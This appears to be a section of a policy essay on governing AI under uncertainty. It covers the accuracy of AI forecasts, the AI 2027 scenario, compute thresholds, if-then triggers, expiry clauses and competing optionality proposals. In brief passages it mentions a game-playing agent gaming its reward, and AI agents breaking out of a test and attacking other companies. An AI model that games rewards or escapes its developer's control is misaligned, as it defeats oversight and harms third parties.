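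Researchers can look for canaries by asking forecasters how their predictions would change if a particular event happened. Events that would change the forecasts a great deal are good candidates. METR (2025) did something like this with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, to predict how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society under various hypothetical developments. With only 18 participants, this was a pilot and not a tested warning system.

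Canaries can also fail because progress takes a different route from the one experts expected. If experts think a dangerous model will need a new form of memory, officials may watch for that while developers reach the same ability by scaling up an existing method.

### How accurate are forecasts of AI?

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast years early, scoring 33 percent on one set of the problems after the survey closed on 20 December.

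The forecast was too low, but it's hard to say by how much. The website that hosts the test keeps changing its problems, and GPT-5.2 earned its score on those from the third quarter of 2025. A later set could be harder. A reader of FRI's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, although the best four had solved three between them. The median forecast of 14 percent amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. If the 15 problems were a random sample, five correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate from about 15 to 58 percent. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a best score of 53 percent by the end of 2025, presumably on different problems or under different conditions.

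The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a larger tournament from 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results for the 38 questions resolved so far. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't sceptical of all progress.

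Forecasters have sometimes done better. In a survey about AI progress during 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were close on several tests but far too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skills. The table combines results from these surveys.

| What people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, on one set of problems |
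| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 to $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

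For the last two rows, the ranges give the separate medians for experts and superforecasters.

FRI also compared the 2022 forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Officials could therefore start with a trend line and ask experts mainly what might change it. But a trend is least helpful when it has just changed. Todd thinks his own forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last.

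Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects more accurately than its abilities. Todd and most of the people whose predictions he reviewed expected no large effect on growth or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. This gives some further support to the silent path that Forethought describes.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Some scenarios include enough numbers for people to check them. In AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then improves itself into superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, compare it with what happened in 2025.

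They found that measurable progress was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most predictions without numbers were on schedule. For example, they had expected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In July 2026 they raised their overall estimate to about 75 percent of the predicted speed, and that August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

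These judgments are self-assessments, and the result depends on how the numbers are combined. For instance, averaging individual predictions gives 75 percent, while averaging by category gives no more than 66 percent. Still, few other forecasts were specific enough to grade. For a policymaker, a scenario whose milestones arrive a little late may be more useful than a forecast that puts them decades away.

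After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November 2026 was less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo's median forecast had been the end of 2028.

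These changes could reflect good forecasters responding to important evidence. But the new estimate depends heavily on one partly redacted report about one company, and the group hasn't settled on why its model was wrong. A government that rewrote its plans after each such update could end up with no stable policy.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are becoming good forecasters. Harford reports that on ForecastBench, a test run by FRI, superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and the general public 62.8. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time.

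AI forecasting could make signposts much cheaper to monitor. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Few governments would therefore do it every month for dozens of assumptions, but an AI system could update all of those forecasts every day.

Policymakers, however, mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a dangerous model would be by 2035 if governments adopted a compute cap. In a test around 2025, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still worse than superforecasters at answering conditional questions.

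Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, if governments adopt a cap only after a frightening accident, dangerous models could be more common in futures with a cap than in futures without one, even though the cap made them less likely. Harford is also concerned that large companies control the AI systems. An AI company would have an interest in how its model answered questions about regulating AI companies.

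### Long lists and shared mistakes

Careful planners can think of far more possible disruptions than anyone can monitor. Dewar and colleagues advise them to start with too many assumptions, but consider 2,000 "clearly too many". If planners have to shorten the list, they should rank assumptions by how much damage a failure would do and how likely it is. But this could remove an important assumption because its failure seems unlikely. Dewar and colleagues point out that planners once thought the threat to Western Europe was unlikely to disappear, so they might well have dropped the assumption that it would persist.

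A long list also produces more false alarms. If officials watch 30 signposts and each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in any year, they should expect three a year on average. After a while they may stop paying attention.

Asking more experts has limited value, because experts read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If 100 forecasters made independent errors, averaging their forecasts would cut the typical error to a tenth. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors were 0.5, averaging would cut the error by only about 30 percent, making the panel about as accurate as two independent forecasters. Experts, superforecasters and the general public all underestimated recent AI progress, which suggests that they shared much of their error. The panels do learn, however, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*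 reports that the institute's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

Governments also cannot rely on past accuracy alone to decide which forecasters to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks such as human extinction. Someone who accurately predicts AI test scores a year ahead may have no special insight into whether people can control superintelligence.

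### Warnings that nobody has to act on

A correct warning helps only if someone responds to it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones. In response to METR's report, for example, Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown, but METR cannot order Anthropic to do either. Nor can it insist on seeing the evidence again, because outside evaluators' access still depends on company policy, as Mother Jones points out. Officials who see a signpost will still have to start debating whether to act, unless legislators have already attached a legal duty to it.

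They would have that argument while experts still disagreed about what the signpost meant. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's report, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50 percent. He therefore thinks a good plan has to work if superintelligence arrives that year and needs a fallback in case it takes much longer.

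## How can policy be designed to withstand change?

Officials who see that an assumption has failed need legal authority to respond. Legislators can provide it in advance by letting an agency update definitions, creating duties that take effect if certain events occur, scheduling reviews or planning replacements. These provisions make a rule easier to repair when technology changes, but some also make it easier for a government or company that dislikes the rule to weaken it.

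### Misspecified rules

In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI program to play a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for scoring points, assuming this would lead it to finish the race quickly. The program instead drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly. Winter and Bullock (2024), in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, argue that laws go wrong in a similar way. A law is misspecified when it relies on a substitute for its real purpose and the substitute doesn't serve that purpose.

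The substitute can cover too little. In 1992 the US Congress put royalties on digital recording equipment because it expected digital audio tape to become common in homes. The law's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. People then began keeping music on their computers, and an appeals court ruled that the law did not apply to an early MP3 player, though it accepted that this ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

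The substitute can also cover too much. One architect of a 1998 copyright law said its ban on decryption devices was aimed at physical "black boxes". Pirates used free software instead, so courts applied the ban to code that people shared online, which raised questions about free speech.

Winter and Bullock recommend using fewer substitutes, reviewing rules often, updating them quickly and writing the purpose into the law. They don't expect legislators to avoid substitutes altogether. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a crude definition of safe driving, but drivers and police can apply it much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

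A statement of purpose helps judges mainly when a law's wording is unclear. In the MP3 case, a Senate report described what Congress wanted, but the court still followed the plain text. A compute threshold leaves little to interpret, so a statement of purpose would be more useful to an agency deciding whether to change the number than to a judge.

### Letting an agency update the rule

The EU AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a measure that amends a detail of an EU law. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The change takes effect if neither objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

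The Commission has a separate power to add individual models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientists, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

These powers make it possible to update an outdated number without a new law. The EU did need a new law to postpone the high-risk duties, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. A delegated act might not be much faster if drafting time is included, but it doesn't need a new majority in favour.

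Such a power can fail because nobody uses it. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing the threshold was a priority for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in early December. Companies may value this stability, since enforcement began only in August.

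The Act also gives the Commission little guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Under the Act, the threshold should "reflect the state of the art", which is a reason to raise it as training runs grow, but the Act also mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. According to LexisNexis, the Commission gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. It could therefore change the threshold without a better understanding of which models are dangerous.

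An agency can update only what legislators have delegated. The Commission can't shift the Act's focus from models to the companies that make them, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, is a more rigid example. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, consider this limit more or less obsolete by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 was a leading reasoning model, and the final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments, and the bill would still have covered the largest American developers. But correcting the limit would have required another bill, and legislators had probably fixed it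 in the text to reassure small companies.

### Triggers and if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. For example, a law could require developers to protect a model's weights against theft once tests show that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies don't have to pay for that protection until then, and legislators don't have to find a new majority during a crisis.

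A trigger works only if people can tell whether its condition has been met. OpenAI and Microsoft never had a usable test for AGI, and Anthropic found that its biological tests could neither show that a model was safe nor prove that it was dangerous. A trigger should therefore specify what happens after an unclear result. Uncertainty will usually favour release if the duty starts only after proof of danger, and delay if the duty starts unless the developer proves safety.

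Combining tests involves a similar choice. Suppose each of two independent tests misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10 percent of the time. If a positive result on either test triggers the duty, the law misses only 4 percent of dangerous models but flags 19 percent of safe ones. If both must be positive, it flags only 1 percent of safe models but misses 36 percent of dangerous ones.

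Developers will also learn to do well on whatever test the law names. Regulators usually replace a test after it stops working. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recommends designing oversight to detect when its own measures are becoming unreliable. A regulator could, for instance, keep some test questions secret and check whether models do much better on the public ones.

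### Review and expiry

A scheduled review makes officials look at a rule even when nobody is complaining about it. This helps with gradual changes, such as AI training becoming cheaper, but does little if the reviewers can only write a report. The Montreal Protocol's reviews were effective partly because the governments reviewing its limits could also tighten them.

An expiry date has a stronger effect, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. This gets rid of useless rules that legislators would never get around to repealing, but it also lets a minority that can block legislation end a useful one. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. Expiry also doesn't guarantee careful reconsideration. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

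Frequent expiry is risky for a policy that has to last. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, a law that expires every three years has about a 41 percent chance of surviving four renewals over twelve years (0.8^4). A law with six-year terms needs only two renewals over the same period and has a 64 percent chance (0.8^2).

Legislators can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which provisions expire. If an exemption from a safety duty lapses after two years, companies that want to keep it have to justify it again, whereas if the duty itself lapses, that burden falls on its supporters.

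### Planning the next measure in advance

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed dynamic adaptive policy pathways in 2013, using Dutch water management as their example. Planners there can't know how fast the sea will rise, but a dyke or reservoir may take decades to plan and build. For each measure, they ask under what conditions it would stop meeting its goal, and roughly when those conditions might arrive in different scenarios. They then map which measures could follow which. After choosing a route, they watch for signs that those conditions are approaching and switch measures before the current one fails.

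A pathway for AI might begin with a compute threshold, then move to a lower one, then to rules for whole companies, and finally to monitoring inference. Planners would mainly need to work out when to start preparing each stage.

Suppose a dangerous ability requires 10^26 operations when a threshold of 10^25 takes effect, and preparing a replacement for the threshold takes 18 months. If the compute required falls threefold a year, the threshold stops covering the ability after about 2.1 years, so officials have to start preparing the replacement about seven months after the threshold takes effect. If the compute falls sixfold a year, the threshold lasts only about 1.3 years, and officials have to start more than two months before it takes effect.

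The method reduces the risk that a policy fails with no replacement ready. It is less reliable for AI than for water management, because planners can measure sea level and it usually changes slowly, while new training methods may appear suddenly or stay secret. Developers also respond to the plan. For example, a company that knows the next stage will cover inference might move its servers abroad before that stage begins. Decisions in one stage can also make a later one unworkable. If a government lets chips spread widely during the first stage, it may no longer be able to monitor inference in the last.

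### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid strict AI regulation for now while rapidly building their ability to regulate later. Their case in the published essay of April 2026 has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
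2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such important civilian and military uses.
4. Building the institutions to do this will take years, so governments can't wait until such AI exists.

A preview of Winter and Bullock's essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. They removed it from the final list, perhaps because people don't have to be optimistic to want a competent government. But their advice to avoid strict rules still depends partly on optimism. They write that nobody can scientifically determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and that they prefer to rely on the observation that new technologies have usually helped society in the long run.

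They also think governments are bad at predicting technology, and give the 1992 law on digital recorders as an example. The table summarises what they think governments should do instead.

| Area | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Information from companies | Developers report sensitive information to a federal agency and publish the rest; independent audits come later |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report serious dangers to a designated agency, even if nobody has broken a law |
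| Information sharing | Create secure channels within and between allied governments, and let companies share safety information without breaching antitrust law |
| Flexible rules | Let agencies update definitions, use if-then commitments, or let companies choose how to reduce their risks |
| Testing | Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and more money, and support independent evaluators |
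| Security | Write detailed voluntary standards for protecting weights and research secrets, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts |
| Hiring | Pay more, recruit faster and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies |
| State laws | Override them only after deciding on a federal approach |

The proposal is radical because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on such measures. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless could still be worth pursuing if it had a 5 percent chance of improving a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Their argument is more convincing for money than for political capital. A legislator who spends months on a hiring bill may not have enough support left to pass a rule on dangerous models.

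Winter and Bullock answer several objections. An agency with new powers might be too eager to use them, so Winter and Bullock want elected officials to supervise it. They accept that delegating decisions to agencies can weaken democracy, but think an unprepared government is more likely to do something undemocratic in a panic. They left broader emergency powers off their list to reduce the danger that a government would abuse its power over AI. Some people prefer private regulators, but Winter and Bullock point out that the main proposals for private regulation still need a capable public office to license and supervise the regulators.

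### The chance to regulate may pass

If public interest is temporary, a government that uses it to prepare may have lost the political chance to impose restrictions by the time it is ready. Winter and Bullock don't directly answer this objection. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, argues that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model opened "a brief window of attention" among policymakers. The writer admits to having a stake in this view, because the think tank works on informing policymakers, but Leicht's warning about plateaus raises the same concern.

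The best available defense of starting with easier policies is that stricter ones, such as a treaty against frontier development, have no realistic chance in the near future, so governments lose little by starting with the easier ones. This is probably true of a treaty, but it's less clear for moderate rules, because Illinois has since passed a law requiring yearly audits.

Policies that place little burden on companies can also disappear. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

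Stix (2021) explains in *Foundations for the Future* that new institutions are hard to change once they exist, so their early design can constrain later policy or make it easier. For instance, an agency that hires experts in testing models may be poorly prepared to track chips.

An if-then law could partly meet the objection. While the issue has attention, legislators would vote for duties that begin only if the danger becomes clear, and a later legislature would have to repeal those duties to avoid them. Winter and Bullock mention if-then commitments as one kind of flexible rule, but they may be more valuable as a way to preserve political support.

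### Barnett's recommendations

Barnett also wants to preserve optionality, but he is mainly concerned with keeping restraint physically possible. Even a very capable agency could not control chips it had no way to find. He recommends that governments:

- track existing chips, require tamper-resistant location devices in new ones, limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing through the cloud
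- keep chip production concentrated by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment
- fund devices that can tell training from inference and withstand attacks by governments
- require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, protect whistleblowers, and consider audits or resident inspectors
- begin diplomacy with an exchange of information between the United States and China, such as the locations of large data centres

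Barnett says these measures would not halt AI development and would cost relatively little today. They overlap with the proposals in *Radical Optionality* on reporting, whistleblowers and audits. But Winter and Bullock want to avoid any significant burden on innovation, and limits on who can buy chips would burden small companies and chip makers.

The two proposals differ most on what to do before the danger is clear. Winter and Bullock want governments to make binding decisions under as little uncertainty as possible. Barnett expects the uncertainty to last until it is too late, because nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. He therefore wants governments to accept some restrictions on hardware now.

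A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose strict regulation costs 1 unit, there is a 20 percent chance that it will prove necessary, and governments will know in a year. If it is necessary but no longer possible, the loss is L units. Regulating now costs 1. If there is a 30 percent chance that regulation becomes impossible during the year, waiting has an expected cost of:

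0.2 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × L) = 0.14 + 0.06L

If the chance of losing the option is 30 percent, waiting is better only if L is below about 14. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 0.19 + 0.01L, and waiting is better up to an L of 81. When L is 50, waiting costs 3.14 units at 30 percent and 0.69 at 5 percent. Measures that reduced the risk from 30 to 5 percent would then make it sensible to wait, and would be worth up to 0.31 units, nearly a third of the cost of regulating immediately.

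This supports Barnett's general approach if his measures are cheap and effective, but they might not reduce the risk much. He leaves research restrictions to a later regime, so none of his five measures slows algorithmic progress, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. Even if governments followed all his advice, a dangerous model could still no longer need many chips.

Bullock (2026) concedes that people confident in the benefits of strict rules will think radical optionality doesn't go far enough, though he expects them to prefer it to the status quo. They can support its reporting rules and still ask for Barnett's controls on chips.

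### Agreement without shared reasons

People can settle a practical question without resolving the theory behind it, because they can support the same measure for different reasons. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one example. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements when a disagreement is hard to resolve and the people involved share urgent practical problems.

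People worried about biased software and people worried about superintelligence could both support a law protecting AI whistleblowers. If the law depended only on fear of superintelligence, a few years of slow AI progress might destroy its support. With both groups behind it, the law could survive one of them losing interest.

Stix and Maas find some historical support for cooperation. In the 1950s and 1960s, American technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed closely on concrete policy goals and stayed in contact with Soviet scientists. They helped prepare the way for the ABM Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas argue, missed a chance to involve politicians in responsible development. A few chosen cases can't show that unity was decisive, but officials plausibly find a divided field easier to ignore.

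Such agreements are weaker when a rule needs updating, because the update may depend on the theory that people agreed to leave aside. For example, two groups might support mandatory reporting of training runs above 10^26 operations, one to learn about the largest companies and the other to find dangerous models. When training becomes cheaper, the group concerned with dangerous models will want to lower the threshold, and the other may see no reason to. If they wrote down in advance who decides on updates, and on what evidence, they would not have to renegotiate the whole rule.

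### Easy to update, easy to weaken

A flexible rule gives future officials more power, whatever their aims. The table compares how people can change several of the rules discussed so far.

| Rule | Who can change it | Evidence required | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Changes in technology | Usually three months, or six if extended |
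| Number in an American statute | The legislature | None | As long as a new bill takes |
| US executive order | The president | None | None |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic | Its own judgement | None that outsiders can enforce |
| MIRI draft treaty's thresholds | A technical body under a council where both powers have a veto | The body's technical judgement | None in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days without approval |

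In each case, the same body can strengthen or weaken the rule, and the standard for weakening it is no higher. This matters because pressure to weaken rules may be more persistent. A company knows what a rule costs it, while the people the rule protects may never know that it helped them.

Legislators could allow an agency to tighten a rule but not relax it, though this assumes that mistakes always leave rules too weak. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the view that rapid technological change requires rapid lawmaking, and warns that law itself can threaten a good future. The policy analyst Dean Ball told Wiblin in an interview that premature regulation could lock society into the wrong tools, such as compute thresholds for models when governments should regulate companies. A rule that officials could never relax would make such mistakes worse and give companies more reason to fight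 it from the start.

A better compromise is to let agencies both tighten and loosen rules, but under different procedures. An agency could tighten a rule quickly, but the change would lapse after a set time unless the agency justified it. To loosen a rule, it would have to give longer notice and publish evidence that the newly exempt models are safe. These requirements would have prevented officials from raising the old export limits on computers just because fast computers had become common. They would also slow the removal of useless rules, which is a real drawback if most models above a threshold are harmless.

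Legislators could also limit the agency's discretion by setting a range within which it may move the threshold, so that no single appointee could make the rule meaningless. A range might also reduce the legal risk in the United States, where, as Winter and Bullock note, recent Supreme Court decisions have restricted how much Congress can delegate.

### Redesigning a compute rule

Suppose a national law has one main clause, which requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to a regulator. The redesigned version below keeps those duties, and its numbers are illustrative.

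| Clause | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None | Prevent AI from helping people cause mass casualties or escaping its developer's control |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above a threshold the regulator sets between 10^24 and 10^26, starting at 10^26, plus any model it designates after tests |
| Lowering the threshold | Requires a new law | 30 days' notice; lapses after a year unless the regulator confirms it after public consultation |
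| Raising it again | Requires a new law | Six months' notice and published tests showing that newly exempt models lack the dangerous abilities |
| Trigger | None | If tests find a dangerous ability, or a model breaks out of a test, the developer must secure it and stop the risky activity until an outside evaluator approves the safeguards |
| Unclear test results | No provision | Count as positive for 90 days while a second evaluator repeats the test |
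| Review | None | Each year the regulator decides whether to change the threshold and publishes its reasons |
| Expiry | None | Exemptions and emergency orders expire, but the basic duties don't |
| Next measure | None | The regulator prepares rules for inference before it needs them |
| Enforcement | The regulator | The regulator and state attorneys general |

If training becomes cheaper at the threefold yearly rate, a dangerous ability that needs 10^26 operations at the start will need only 10^25 after about two years. A developer could train such a model under the old rule without reporting anything, whereas the new rule would let the regulator lower the threshold at a yearly review or designate the model. After about four years, the ability would need only 10^24 operations, the bottom of the permitted range. The regulator would then have to rely on finding and designating individual models,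 perhaps with help from whistleblowers, cloud companies or its own tests of open-weight releases, until legislators approved the next measure. If a developer had already published the weights, the regulator could not recall them under either rule.

A change of government is a harder test for the new rule. If a president who opposes AI regulation took office but lacked the votes to repeal the law, the threshold under the old rule would stay at 10^26, because only the legislature can change it. Under the new rule, an unsympathetic regulator could refuse to lower the threshold or to designate any models, and could write reviews with no substance. But it could not raise the threshold above 10^26, so on paper the new rule would never cover fewer models than the old one. To reverse an earlier reduction, the regulator would have to publish tests that a court could examine.

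Both versions depend on someone enforcing them. Creating an independent regulator may not ensure this. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Letting state attorneys general enforce the new law gives it some protection, although states may lack the expertise to judge the tests. If the new government had the votes for repeal, neither version would survive.

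Suppose agents break out of a test and attack other companies, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Under the old rule, the developer has to report the incident but can continue the test. Legislators might respond with a hurried new law, or lose interest before passing one. Under the new rule, the developer has to stop the test until an outside evaluator approves its safeguards. Any wider emergency order from the regulator expires, which limits the damage from an overreaction. But the law wouldn't help if the agents belonged to a foreign developer it doesn't cover.

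The incident might also happen under the unsympathetic regulator. The regulator could choose not to issue an emergency order or to lower the threshold, but the trigger would apply without its permission, and a state attorney general could go to court if the developer ignored the trigger.
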